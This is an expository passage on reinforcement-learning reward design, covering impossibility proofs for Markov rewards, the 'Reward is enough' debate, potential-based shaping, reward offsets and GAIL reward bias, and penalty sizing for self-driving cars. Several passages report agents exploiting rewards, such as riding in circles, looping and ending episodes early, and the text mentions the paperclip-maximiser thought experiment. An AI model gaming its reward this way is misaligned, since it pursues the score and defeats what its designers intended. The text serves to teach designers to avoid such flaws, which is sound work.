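Abel and colleagues prove one impossibility with a two-state task. An agent alternates between the states, has the same two actions in each, and must take a different action in each. For example, a robot cleans a kitchen and a bathroom in turn, using a red or a blue cloth. To avoid spreading germs, it should use a different colour in each room, but it does not matter which colour goes where. With the kitchen's colour listed first, the policies (red, blue) and (blue, red) are acceptable, and (red, red) and (blue, blue) are not.

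Let K(a) be the reward for using cloth a in the kitchen and B(b) the reward for using cloth b in the bathroom. Starting in the kitchen, the return is

K(a) + γB(b) + γ²K(a) + γ³B(b) + … = f(a) + g(b)

where f(a) = K(a)/(1 − γ²) and g(b) = γB(b)/(1 − γ²). The value of a policy is thus one number for the kitchen cloth plus another for the bathroom cloth. Add up the values of the two acceptable policies:

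f(red) + g(blue) + f(blue) + g(red)

The two unacceptable policies add up to

f(red) + g(red) + f(blue) + g(blue)

Both totals add the same four numbers, so they are equal. If both acceptable policies had higher values than both unacceptable ones, the acceptable policies' total would be larger. So no choice of rewards can rank the policies correctly, whatever the discount factor.

A designer who tries anyway will favor one acceptable policy over the other. Suppose she gives 1 for red in the kitchen, 1 for blue in the bathroom and 0 otherwise. Then (red, blue) is the best policy, but (blue, red) earns 0 and ranks below both policies that spread germs. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to temporal indifference, since the better cloth for the bathroom depends on which one the robot used in the kitchen. The same difficulty arises when an agent in a grid should always move in the same direction,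 but any direction is acceptable.

In another, less troubling counterexample from the paper, Alice insists on a particular action in a state that Bob never reaches. No reward can distinguish two policies that differ only in that state. Bowling and colleagues consider such policies equally good because they produce the same histories. If Alice cares about the state because Bob might reach it one day, she can include that chance in the description of the environment.

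### Checking a task by computer

Abel and colleagues also give a procedure that determines whether a Markov reward can express a task and, if so, finds one. The procedure uses the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards for taking each action in each state. Each weight is the expected number of times the policy takes that action in that state, with later times discounted. The weights don't depend on the rewards, so the procedure can calculate them before finding a reward.

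The requirement that one policy beat another by at least ε is then a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming, a standard method for such problems, finds the rewards that satisfy all the inequalities with the largest possible ε. The procedure returns those rewards if that ε is above zero, and otherwise reports that no such rewards exist.

For the cleaning robot, (red, blue) must rank above (red, red), which requires g(blue) ≥ g(red) + ε. It must also rank (blue, red) above (blue, blue), which requires g(red) ≥ g(blue) + ε. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≥ 2ε, so ε cannot be positive.

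Ten states and four actions already give more than a million policies, too many to compare in pairs. The procedure compares the acceptable policies only with those that differ from one of them in a single state, at most 30 for each. This is enough because improving a bad policy one state at a time eventually produces the best one, and the sequence must include one of these neighbours before it reaches the acceptable set.

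The designer has to decide whether the acceptable policies must all be equally good or only better than the unacceptable ones, because requiring a tie can make an otherwise easy task impossible to express as a reward. Suppose the only unacceptable policy is to use blue in both rooms, and let f and g be the rewards for each color in the first and second rooms. If the other three policies must tie, then f(red) = f(blue) and g(red) = g(blue), so the unacceptable policy ties with them too. If they only have to beat it, a reward of 1 for each use of red works.

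To see how common the problem is, the researchers drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward. The share of sets with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. These results show that the failures also occur outside specially built examples, but not how often they would occur for what people want from robots, because the sets were random.

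The procedure also needs a complete description of a small environment, including how likely each action is to lead to each state. The reward it finds may not work in another environment. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments even when no single reward suits both.

### Several objectives, risk and keeping options open

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies three kinds of goal that arise in ordinary engineering. It requires the reward to rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones, because a learning algorithm in a complex environment seldom finds the best one.

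For goals that combine several objectives, it has been proved that if any single reward gives the right ranking, then a weighted sum of the separate rewards does too. Other rules for combining objectives therefore cannot be written as a single reward, except in special cases where only one objective matters. Such rules include putting one objective strictly before another, maximising the lowest score, counting how many targets the agent meets, and maximising one score once another has reached a minimum.

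Suppose a robot can collect 10 cans a day upstairs, 10 downstairs, or, because the stairs take time, only 4 on each floor. A manager who wants no floor neglected on any day picks the last plan. With a weight of w on upstairs and 1 − w on downstairs, the three plans score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. At least one of the first two scores is always 5 or more, so no weighting selects the manager's plan.

The robot could toss a coin each morning to choose a floor. Each floor would then average 5 cans a day, though one floor would get no service each day. Skalse and Abate define the lowest-score rule by such averages, so by their definition the coin toss is the best of these plans. A weighted sum cannot rank it above all the other plans either. With equal weights, the coin toss and going upstairs every day both score 5.

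Risk aversion fails for a different reason. Skalse and Abate compare a guaranteed 5 with an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble averages 5.5, so an ordinary agent takes it. Economists model a cautious person with a curve that flattens as the amount grows, such as the square root. The guaranteed 5 then scores about 2.236 and the gamble about 1.658 (half the square root of 11), so the cautious person takes the 5.

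Training an agent on the square root of each reward makes it cautious in a task with one step, but can go wrong in a task with two. Without discounting, an agent that earns 5 and then 5 has a total of 10, while one that earns 11 and then 0 has a total of 11. With square roots, the first scores 2.236 + 2.236 = 4.472 and the second only 3.317. The agent now prefers the smaller total, even though neither sequence involves any risk.

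Changing the reward formula does not avoid this. Skalse and Abate prove that if a new reward ranks every conceivable sequence in the same order as the old one, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then the new return is the old return multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant. Neither change makes an agent more cautious. Skalse and Abate allow an exception for environments where some sequences can never occur, but the designer would need to know the environment in detail to use it.

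The third kind of goal is called modal because it concerns what remains possible. An example for a robot is "you should always be able to return to the start". The robot does not have to go back, but it must keep a way back. Suppose a door opens from both sides in one building and locks behind the robot in another. Going through it deserves a penalty only in the second building, although the robot's position and action are the same in both. For any one building, the designer can write an ordinary reward by listing the places that have no way back, but no single reward works in every building.

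This limit is less severe than the other two, because a program with a map could check for a way back and set the reward accordingly. Skalse and Abate object that designers use reinforcement learning precisely for environments they do not know in such detail. They also give a good reason to want modal goals. If a simulator understates a danger, a robot that has learned to stay away from places near it is safer in the real world than one that has learned to avoid only the danger itself.

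An earlier statement of these three results is titled *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, which is a stronger claim than the mathematics supports. The theorems are about Markov rewards, but the hypothesis refers only to a "received scalar signal", which could depend on the past.

### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton made the more ambitious proposal that intelligence and related abilities, such as perception, language and social skill, can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. In one of their examples, an agent receives +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it may have to recognise pebbles, learn how tides move them, persuade people to help, invent tools or found a company. This proposal is about which abilities a reward can bring about. The reward hypothesis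 is about which goals a reward can express, so a reader could accept either one and reject the other.

The four researchers write that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and cautious or risk-seeking attitudes. They also regard methods for handling several objectives as solutions to special cases that a solution to the general problem would cover.

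In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that a single reward could produce some abilities, such as learning and imitation, but they recommend vector rewards, which are lists of separate numbers. A self-driving car, for example, could have one number each for travel time, energy use and expected harm. They point out that weighted sums miss some good compromises, such as the plan of 4 cans on each floor. They also argue that the vector is the general case, because a single number is a list with one entry.

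That last argument is formally correct, but an agent with three scores still has to choose one action, so it needs a rule for combining them. If the rule satisfies the five conditions, the agent behaves as if it had a single reward, so the vector can change its behavior only if the rule breaks one of them.

The practical case for vectors is better. If the manager decides that downstairs now matters more, a robot that has learned about each floor separately can change its plan at once, while one that has only seen the total has to learn again. Separate scores also make it easier to find out after an accident which trade-off went wrong. If the agent meets a trade-off unlike any in its training, it can refer the decision to a person. Vamplew and colleagues give the example of a parrot getting loose in an automated factory whose controller has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production.

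Their biological argument is weaker. Animals have many drives, and food is worth more to a hungry animal than to a full one, so the relative importance of the drives keeps changing. But a single reward can depend on hunger if hunger is part of the state. The food-and-water agent that Singh, Lewis and Barto studied had two drives, and four numbers were enough to specify its reward. Hamidi and Deacon, themselves critics of the reward hypothesis, concede that having several drives does not refute it. Their argument rests mainly on the form of the drives. Body temperature has to stay within limits, and a limit on risk, as in the foraging example, can be impossible to express as something to maximise.

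Vamplew and colleagues also note that the pebble collector closely resembles a well-known thought experiment in which a machine built to make paperclips uses up the world's resources. Adding a separate score for safety would help only if the designers think of the right harms and combine the scores sensibly. A vector makes those choices easier to inspect.

### Adding history to the state

The impossibility proofs assume a fixed definition of the state, and many of them no longer apply if the designer can add to it. In the cleaning task, the designer could include the colour of the last cloth in the state and give the robot a reward of 1 each time the colour changes. Both acceptable policies would then earn the maximum, and both unacceptable ones would earn nothing.

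Bowling and colleagues show that a similar method works for any preferences that satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Such preferences give every history a utility. The designer sets the reward for each step to the amount by which that step changes the utility of the history so far. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, and temporal indifference is no longer necessary.

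For the cautious agent, only the total so far matters from the history. The designer can set each reward to the square root of the new total minus the square root of the old one. Earning 5 and then 5 now gives rewards of 2.236 and 0.926, which add up to 3.162, the square root of 10. Earning 11 and then 0 gives rewards of 3.317 and 0, so the larger total is ahead again. Abel and Ho mention 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues on stock-augmented returns, in which the agent keeps a running record of its rewards and can pursue goals such as keeping its return within a given range.

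This defence of scalar reward is strong and answers most of the counterexamples that depend on order or memory. It does not answer the foraging animal example, because the limit there applies to the average risk over everything that might happen, and no record of what did happen contains that average. It also does not help a designer who cannot compare two values.

The extra memory can also make learning harder. An agent that chooses between two actions 20 times can produce more than a million different records of its choices. If its state is the full record, it almost never sees the same state twice and has little chance to learn from repetition. A short summary, such as the last cloth or the running total, avoids this, but the designer has to know what to put in it.

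### Why a reward for every policy proves little

Another defence is that for any policy that names one action for each state, some Markov reward makes that policy the best one. The designer gives the agent a reward of 1 whenever it takes the action the policy names and 0 otherwise. Following the policy always yields a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), and taking a different action in any state the agent visits yields less.

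Skalse and Abate accept this result and call the problem "rather trivial" when we define a task this way. To write such a reward for the game of Go, the designer would need to know the right move in every position. Someone who knew that could program the moves directly and would not need reinforcement learning. Bowling and colleagues similarly object that defining goals as behaviour leaves the agent with nothing to work out.

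As a small illustration, Abel and colleagues chose two very cautious policies for a grid with a fire, used their procedure to build a reward from them, and trained agents on it. Those agents quickly learned one of the two policies, while agents given an ordinary reward for reaching the goal and a penalty for the fire settled on slightly different behaviour. The researchers expected the fast learning because the reward already contained much of the knowledge needed for the solution.

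A reward for matching a policy also does little to distinguish serious mistakes from minor ones. Suppose one taxi departs from the ideal policy once in a journey by driving through a red light, and another does so ten times by choosing the slower lane. Ignoring discounting, the first taxi has the higher return. The reward identifies the best policy correctly but ranks these two in the wrong order. This matters because a trained taxi is far more likely to resemble one of them than to be perfect.

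### What to change when one number fails

The remedy depends on why the single reward failed. If the right action depends on something that happened earlier, the designer can add that event to the state. Engineers often do this with a reward machine, a small diagram of stages in which events move the agent from one stage to another. For "fetch the key, then open the door", the machine has one stage for before the agent has the key and another for after, and opening the door earns a reward only in the second. The agent needs to know its stage and position, but not the full history.

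A designer who needs to combine objectives by a rule other than a weighted sum can keep several rewards. Two are enough for the cleaning robot, with no added memory. One counts uses of the red cloth, the other counts uses of the blue cloth, and a policy is acceptable if both counts are above zero. For rules whose result changes smoothly with each reward's score, Skalse and Abate outline a training method that adjusts the policy in whichever direction improves the combined result. A rule whose result jumps suddenly, such as counting how many targets the agent has met, needs a different method.

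The designer can also keep a fixed limit as a constraint separate from the reward and look for the policy that earns the most reward while respecting it. This requires constrained training and, in cases like the foraging animal, a policy that sometimes acts at random.

Some goals are easier to state in a language other than numerical reward. Temporal logic, which computer scientists developed for checking programs, has expressions for "always", "eventually" and "until", so a designer can write "never enter the laboratory until the alarm is off" without choosing a number. Other researchers write goals as short programs that produce rewards. Abel and Ho compare about a dozen of these languages and find that the more expressive ones can be harder to compute with. For example, strict priorities between objectives do not fit the step-by-step methods that make Markov rewards easy to work with.

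A designer who cannot compare two values herself cannot use any of these languages to compare them. She can instead have the agent present the options and leave the decision to a person.

Many designers will use one weighted sum anyway, because it is simple and the standard tools support it. Skalse and Abate leave open how much worse the result can be than if the designer had optimized the real goal. In a small case, a designer can work this out by listing a few policies and comparing the reward's ranking with the ranking they want. For the robot on two floors, listing three policies is enough to show that the top plan leaves one floor without service under any weighting.

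## How to write a punishment: the sign and the zero point

A designer who uses a single number as the reward must still decide which events to punish, and the natural way to punish them is with a negative reward. Whether the minus sign affects the best behaviour depends largely on whether the agent can end the task. An agent that has finished receives zero reward from then on, so the best behaviour depends on whether the total reward from continuing would be above or below zero.

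### How punishment became a negative number

The first designs for learning machines treated punishment as a separate operation from reward. Barto quotes a 1948 report in which Alan Turing described a "pleasure-pain system". When the system had no rule for a situation, it chose at random and recorded the choice provisionally. A pleasure signal made all the provisional entries permanent and a pain signal erased them, but neither signal had a magnitude.

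Learning automata, which the Russian mathematician M. L. Tsetlin worked on in the 1960s, also kept the signals separate. These very simple machines choose between a few actions and get either a reward or a penalty after each choice, so their designer never has to decide how bad a penalty is. For example, a machine might have five levels of commitment to each of two actions. A reward moves it one level deeper into its current action. A penalty moves it one level back or, if it is already at the shallowest level, makes it switch to the other action.

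Punishment in Michie's tic-tac-toe machine was closer to arithmetic, since removing beads after a loss reversed the effect of adding them after a win. In the pole-balancing task that Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson used in 1983, punishment was an ordinary number. The learner pushes a cart left or right along a short track to balance a pole hinged to the top of the cart. Anderson (1987), in *Strategy Learning with Multilayer Connectionist Representations*, gave the same task to a network with an extra layer. The reward was −1 if the pole leaned more than 12 degrees or the cart hit the end of the track, and 0 at every other step.

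Random pushes kept the pole up for about 12 steps. Anderson's two-layer network reached an average of about 120,000 steps per attempt, after about 8,000 failures, without ever receiving a positive reward. It could do this because part of the network learned to predict failure, and changes in that prediction served as feedback. Suppose the predicted return is −0.6 before a push and −0.3 after it, with a discount factor of 0.9. The feedback is then 0 + 0.9 × (−0.3) − (−0.6) = 0.33, which is positive, so the push becomes more likely even though the reward was 0.

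### Adding the same number to every reward

Suppose a designer adds a constant c to every reward. In a task that never ends, the return of every policy changes by

c + γc + γ²c + γ³c + … = c/(1 − γ)

Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Sutton and Barto set the proof as an exercise in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, using the five-by-five grid with the 10-point and 5-point squares. If we subtract 3 from every reward in that grid, the two prizes become 7 and 2, a bump into the edge becomes −4, and an ordinary move becomes −3. With γ at 0.9, every value falls by 30, and the 10-point square's value under the best policy drops from 24.4 to −5.6. Nearly every reward is now a punishment, but the best policy is still to walk straight back to the same square.

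Their next exercise asks about a task that can end. An episode of T steps collects the constant only T times, so its return changes by

c + γc + … + γᵀ⁻¹c = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

or simply by cT without discounting. T depends on what the agent does. A negative constant takes more from long episodes than from short ones, and a positive constant gives more to long ones, so either can change which policy is best.

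Sutton and Barto write both kinds of task in the same form by treating the end of an episode as a move into a state that the agent never leaves and that always gives a reward of 0. Adding c to the rewards of the task doesn't change those later zeros. If the designer added c to them as well, every policy would again gain c/(1 − γ). Because the reward after finishing stays at 0, a reward below 0 makes a step worse than having finished, and a reward above 0 makes it better.

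Pole balancing shows how much it can matter to shift every reward by 1. The textbook suggests a reward of +1 for every step on which the pole stays up. Without discounting, an attempt then scores the number of steps it lasted. Subtracting 1 from every reward gives Anderson's version, with 0 for each good step and −1 for a failure. Without discounting, every failed attempt then scores −1 however long it lasted, so the agent has no reason to put off failing. Discounting restores that reason, just as it gives the maze robot a reason to hurry.

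For the maze robot, the same shift makes discounting unnecessary. The robot gets −1 for every step before the last and 0 for the escape, so escaping at the tenth step scores −9 and at the fiftieth −49. The blog post *Optimal value function of shifted rewards* (2020) says that a designer may have wanted this version from the start, but that in general a shift can misstate the goal.

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change how policies rank if every episode has the same length, or if the agent gets exactly one undiscounted reward per episode, as when a program marks a language model's finished answer. In that case, rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one give the same ranking as rewards of 0 and −1, although training may go differently.

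Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is safer than adding a constant, because it preserves the ranking of policies whether or not the task ends. Doubling only the penalties, or only the prize, changes the trade-off between them. Multiplying by a negative number reverses the ranking, so a misplaced minus sign in the code can make the worst policy score highest.

### When a step penalty makes failure the best choice

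Designers often penalize the agent for each step so that it will hurry. Suppose the goal is worth +10 and is five steps away, while a pit worth −10 is one step away. Both end the episode, and there is no discounting. With a penalty of p for every step, including the last, going to the goal scores 10 − 5p and jumping into the pit scores −10 − p.

| Penalty per step | Going to the goal | Jumping into the pit |
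|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −10 |
| 2 | 0 | −12 |
| 4 | −10 | −14 |
| 5 | −15 | −15 |
| 6 | −20 | −16 |

With a penalty above 5, the pit is the best choice. At 4, the goal is still the best choice even though its total is negative, because every alternative is worse. The threshold is the difference between the two endings divided by the difference in the number of steps needed to reach them, here 20/4 = 5. If the goal were 21 steps away, the threshold would be 20/20 = 1. A step penalty that works on a small test course can therefore make a robot give up in a large building.

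Separate rewards and penalties can add up to the same mistake. Suppose a walking robot earns 0.3 per step for moving forward and loses 0.5 for the energy it uses, and the episode ends when it falls. Each step of good walking scores −0.2, so a thousand steps score −200, while falling over immediately scores close to 0. Each number looks reasonable alone, but the designer has to compare the total for an ordinary step with 0. She also has to consider every event that ends the episode, including a program crash or an action that switches the robot off.

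A well-known grid in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (fourth edition) adds chance to the problem. It is four squares wide and three high, with one blocked square in the middle row. The top right corner is an exit worth +1, and the square directly below it is an exit worth −1. A move goes in the intended direction eight times in ten and slips to one side or the other the rest of the time. All other moves earn the same reward. Solving the grid without discounting gives these thresholds:

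| Once the reward per move falls below | The best policy changes as follows |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agent starts to leave at all, by the +1 exit if it can |
| −0.027 | Next to the −1 exit, it heads directly for the +1 exit and accepts the risk of slipping |
| −0.045 | From the bottom row, it takes the short cut past the −1 exit |
| −1.65 | Next to the −1 exit, it walks straight into it |

When the reward per move is between −0.027 and 0, an agent next to the −1 exit repeatedly pushes against the blocked square on its other side until a slip carries it up or down. The penalty per move is so small that wasting several moves is better than taking a one-in-ten chance of slipping into the bad exit. Changing the penalty therefore also changes how much danger the agent accepts, even if the designer was thinking only about speed.

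The last threshold follows the same rule as the pit example. From the square next to the −1 exit, the +1 exit is one move farther away and its reward is 2 higher. If moves never slipped, the agent would choose the −1 exit once the penalty per move exceeded 2. Slips make the +1 exit slower and riskier to reach, so the actual threshold is lower.

### When a step bonus keeps the agent from finishing

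The opposite mistake is to reward the agent for each step, for example for staying upright or keeping in its lane. Suppose the goal is again worth +10, with a discount factor of 0.9 and no pit, and the agent gets a bonus b at every step, including the one that reaches the goal. An agent one step from the goal scores 10 + b by finishing and b + 0.9b + 0.81b + … = 10b by wandering forever. Wandering scores higher if 10b > 10 + b, so if b is above 10/9, or about 1.11.

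The distance to the goal does not change this threshold, because the agent faces the same choice at the last step wherever it started. From five steps away, with a bonus of 1, reaching the goal scores about 10.66 and wandering scores 10. With a bonus of 1.2, reaching the goal scores about 11.47 and wandering scores 12.

The threshold depends heavily on the discount factor γ. The bonus must stay below 10(1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.10 at γ = 0.99. Without discounting, an agent that wanders forever earns an unlimited return from any positive bonus. Raising γ to make an agent more farsighted may therefore also give it a reason never to finish, even if the reward function stays the same.

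### Rewarding progress without rewarding circles

If the only reward is at the goal, an agent may take a very long time to find it, so designers often add smaller rewards for progress. This is called reward shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm used it in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998) to teach an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. When they rewarded progress towards the goal but did not penalize riding away from it, the agent learned to ride in circles.

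Suppose the agent earns 0.1 for each metre it moves towards the goal, and one lap of a circle takes it 20 metres closer and then 20 metres away. Each lap earns 2, and the agent can ride any number of laps. If it also loses 0.1 for each metre it moves away, a lap earns nothing.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. The designer gives each state a number, its potential, written Φ (phi). It might be minus the distance to the goal. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward of

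F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting, the shaping reward is the change in potential. The agent loses as much for moving back as it gained for moving closer to the goal, so the shaping rewards around any loop add up to zero.

With discounting, the bonus for a step toward the goal no longer equals the penalty for a step back, but the shaping rewards still don't favour pacing back and forth over walking straight to the goal. In a corridor where the potential is minus the number of steps to the goal and γ is 0.9, moving from four steps away to three earns 0.9 × (−3) + 4 = 1.3, and moving back loses only 0.6, so each round trip has a positive total. The four steps of a direct walk earn 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, which add up to 4 after discounting. Pacing forever also adds up to 4, so only the reward for reaching the goal distinguishes the two.

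This works in general because the discounted potentials cancel between one step and the next. In a task of T steps, what remains is

γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state)

If the potential is 0 wherever the episode ends, the first term vanishes. In a task that never ends, the term shrinks to zero if the potentials are bounded. Either way, the total depends only on where the agent started. Every policy gains the same amount, so the ranking of all policies stays the same, including the order of the bad ones.

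It is easy to overlook the condition that every ending must have a potential of 0, including failures close to the goal. Suppose rewards are not discounted, a designer bases potential on closeness to the goal, and a pit right beside the goal ends the episode. If she sets the goal's potential to 0 but leaves the pit's at 9, falling into the pit earns 9 points more in shaping rewards than reaching the goal does.

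The same formula gives a safe way to add a constant c to the reward in a task that can end. Let every state have the potential −c/(1 − γ), except the end, which has 0. Each ordinary step then earns an extra c, and the final step earns an extra c/(1 − γ), as much bonus as the agent would have collected by going on forever. In the example with a bonus of 1.2 and γ at 0.9, the final step earns an extra 12. From five steps away, reaching the goal scores about 18.56 and wandering scores 12. The difference is about 6.56, the same as without the bonus.

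Ng and colleagues also show that their rule is necessary unless the designer knows more about the environment, because added rewards that do not come from a potential may make a worse policy the best one. If she knows that the bicycle cannot turn round on the track, for example, a one-sided bonus for progress does no harm. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result by identifying all the reward changes that leave a given task's best policies unchanged.

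Q-learning and similar algorithms start from initial estimates, often zero. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that giving the agent potential-based shaping rewards leads to the same updates as adding the potentials to those initial estimates. The designer's hint about which states are promising therefore gives the agent a head start without changing its goal.

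For the same reason, a potential cannot express a penalty that is meant to change the best policy, such as one that keeps a robot from bumping into people. Engineers don't always use potentials where they would fit, either. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated running humanoid, observes that most successful robots trained by reinforcement learning have used simpler, direct bonuses, which aren't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Earlier reports that potentials speed up learning came mostly from grids and other small systems. An engineer who uses direct bonuses has to check by hand for loops that let the agent keep collecting reward.

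### When a formula chooses the sign

In imitation learning, the designer gives the agent examples of an expert's behaviour instead of writing a reward. One method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a second program, the discriminator, to estimate the probability D that a given action in a given state came from the expert and not from the agent. The agent's reward depends on D.

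Two common formulas for this reward are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. Both give higher rewards to actions that look more like the expert's. But with the first, every step is at least as good as having finished, while with the second, no step is better than having finished.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, use a task with three states to show that the positive formula can reward looping more than following the expert's route. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. The looping agent returns once from the second state to the first before repeating the expert's route. The step back earns close to 0, because the expert never takes it. For the looping agent, D settles at 1/2 for the step from the first state to the second and at 2/3 for the step to the goal. With logarithms to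 base 10, those steps earn about 0.30 and 0.48. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route scores about 0.77 and the loop about 1.06. The expert's route would score higher only if the reward for the step from the first state to the second were less than about 2% of the reward for the step to the goal, and it is about 63%.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) gets a similar result for a perfect discriminator, which gives a fixed reward for each expert action and 0 for anything else. An agent can copy the expert until one step before the goal, then alternate forever between a wrong action and a right one. It loses one reward now but gets one at every second step afterwards, and those later rewards are together worth γ/(1 − γ²) times the one it lost. This ratio is more than 1 if γ is above about 0.618. At γ = 0.9 it is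 about 4.7, and γ is usually higher than that in practice.

The negative formula pushes the agent to end the episode early. If only success can end the episode, this bias looks like skill. Jena and colleagues tested this by fixing D at 0.5, so that the agent received the same negative reward at every step and no information about the expert. In the simpler grids, it still learned to complete the task. Success on such a task is therefore weak evidence that an agent has imitated the expert, and researchers need a control like this one to check for imitation.

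The bias does damage when failure can also end the episode. In one of the grids, the agent should open a red door and then a blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode whether or not the red one was opened first. In another, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In a third, the agent can end the episode by stepping into lava. Agents with the negative formula learned poor policies in tasks like these, as we would expect from the pit example.

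Kostrikov and colleagues let the discriminator assign a reward to the state after the end, instead of treating that state as worth 0. The reward depends on how often the expert and the agent reach that state. The return from the final step is then its own reward plus γ/(1 − γ) times the learned one, which has the same form as the final reward that makes adding a constant safe. The zero point now comes from the expert's behaviour, and the designer doesn't have to know in advance whether the task is about surviving or finishing. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes the practical drawback that the method turns a task that ends into one that formally never does and requires changes to the environment's software.

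Jena and colleagues raise a more serious objection. The method uses the same final state for every ending, so it can reward the agent for finishing, however it finishes. In their tests, the method also settled on poor policies when there were wrong ways to finish. They prefer the formula log D − log(1 − D), which is positive when D is above 0.5 and negative when D is below it. They prove that, with a perfect discriminator, neither looping nor quitting early beats copying the expert.

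But Kostrikov and colleagues had found a problem with that formula. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the agent's clumsy actions, so most rewards are negative, and agents often learn to end the episode instead of imitating the expert. The proof does not cover this stage, because it compares ending the episode with a complete expert performance, which the agent cannot yet produce. Jena and colleagues got better results with the formula, but in small grids where a demonstration lasts about ten steps, and they averaged over three runs. Their evidence supports it for short tasks with several endings. For tasks in which the agent must survive a long time, the choice is still open, and a designer should check early in training how her agent's episodes end.

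### Whether a negative reward is bad for the agent

The sign alone cannot settle whether a reward of −1 is a small amount of suffering. In the five-by-five grid, subtracting 3 made nearly every reward negative but left the best behaviour the same, so nobody who watched the two trained agents could tell which had received the punishments. The agents' experiences, if they have any, could still differ, but someone who thinks negative rewards hurt needs a reason to put the boundary at the designer's zero. Brian Tomasik, who writes about suffering in animals and machines, argued in 2014 that even simple reinforcement learners deserve a very small amount of moral weight. In 2015 the computer scientists Mayank Daswani and Jan Leike proposed defining such an agent's happiness as the difference between how well things go and how well it expected them to go, which is close to the feedback in Anderson's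 pole balancer. In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward leaves this difference unchanged once the agent's expectations have adjusted. By their definition, an agent is happy if it gets a return of −1 when it expected −5, but not if it gets 1 when it expected 5.

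## How large to make a penalty, and how to check it

The size of a penalty sets an exchange rate between harms and gains. If a delivery robot gets 1 point for each parcel it delivers and loses 20 for each vase it breaks, one vase is worth 20 parcels, and the robot does better to break a vase whenever that lets it deliver more than 20 extra parcels. Only the ratio between the two numbers matters. Most harms are uncertain when the agent acts, so this ratio also determines how much risk the agent should take, which a designer can calculate before training.

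### The crash rate that a penalty allows

Suppose a self-driving car gets +10 for completing a trip, −100 for crashing and 0 for staying parked. If the chance of a crash is q, the expected reward for setting out is

10(1 − q) − 100q = 10 − 110q

This is above 0 whenever q is below 1/11, so under these rewards the car should set out even if it crashes on one trip in twelve. The rewards are in the right order, since everyone prefers a completed trip to a parked car and a parked car to a crash, but the gaps between them are the wrong size.

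To find a better penalty, the designer starts from the crash risk she would accept. If she would accept one crash in a million trips, driving and parking should score the same at that rate. The penalty P must then satisfy 10 × 999,999 = P × 1, so P is 9,999,990, or about 10 million.

The same calculation works for other gambles. Let S be the return if the risky action succeeds, C the return if it goes wrong, and I the return from the safe alternative. The risky and safe actions score the same when the chance of failure is

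q = (S − I)/(S − C)

This is called the indifference point. Each return has to include every reward and penalty the agent receives along the way, discounted at the rate used in training. At γ = 0.99, a penalty that arrives 200 steps after the decision is discounted to about 13% of its size.

Someone still has to decide that one in a million is acceptable. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that a designer can add outcomes up without inventing weights. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, a figure used to judge how much a small reduction in the risk of death is worth. If the +10 stands for $10 and every crash kills one person, a penalty of 11.6 million makes driving worthwhile as long as there is less than about one crash in 1.16 million trips.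 Pricing deaths this way doesn't help a designer who accepts no risk of death.

The learner may also never receive the full value of a very large penalty, because some training programs clip rewards to a fixed range, often −1 to 1. Knox warns about this in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, using the example of −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for reaching the destination. If the program clips the penalty to −1, the indifference point moves from about one crash in a million trips to one in two.

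### What published driving rewards allow

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They examined ten closely, usually after writing to the researchers for missing details, and developed eight checks for reward functions. A reward function that fails any of the first four has a fault, while failing any of the others is a warning.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for a style of driving as well as for results? | Yes in 13 of 19 papers |
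| Does it rank a safe outcome above a crash? | No in 7 of 9 |
| Does it allow only as much risk as people would accept? | No in all 9 |
| Has the agent learned to exploit a loophole? | One mild case, a racing car that always steered back to the centre of the track |
| Does the reward leave out something important, such as passenger comfort? | No count |
| Does it count one outcome twice, such as repair costs that are also part of a crash penalty? | No count |
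| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | Yes for all 8 teams that described their process |
| Does the paper leave out part of the task's definition? | Yes in 9 of 10 |

For the ranking check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. Only nine of the ten rewards allowed the comparison, because a crash was impossible in the other task. These are four of the nine:

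| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Completed trip | Highest crash risk at which driving scores better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in a simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | A certain crash |
| Highway driving | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 | A certain crash |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 1 trip in 6 |
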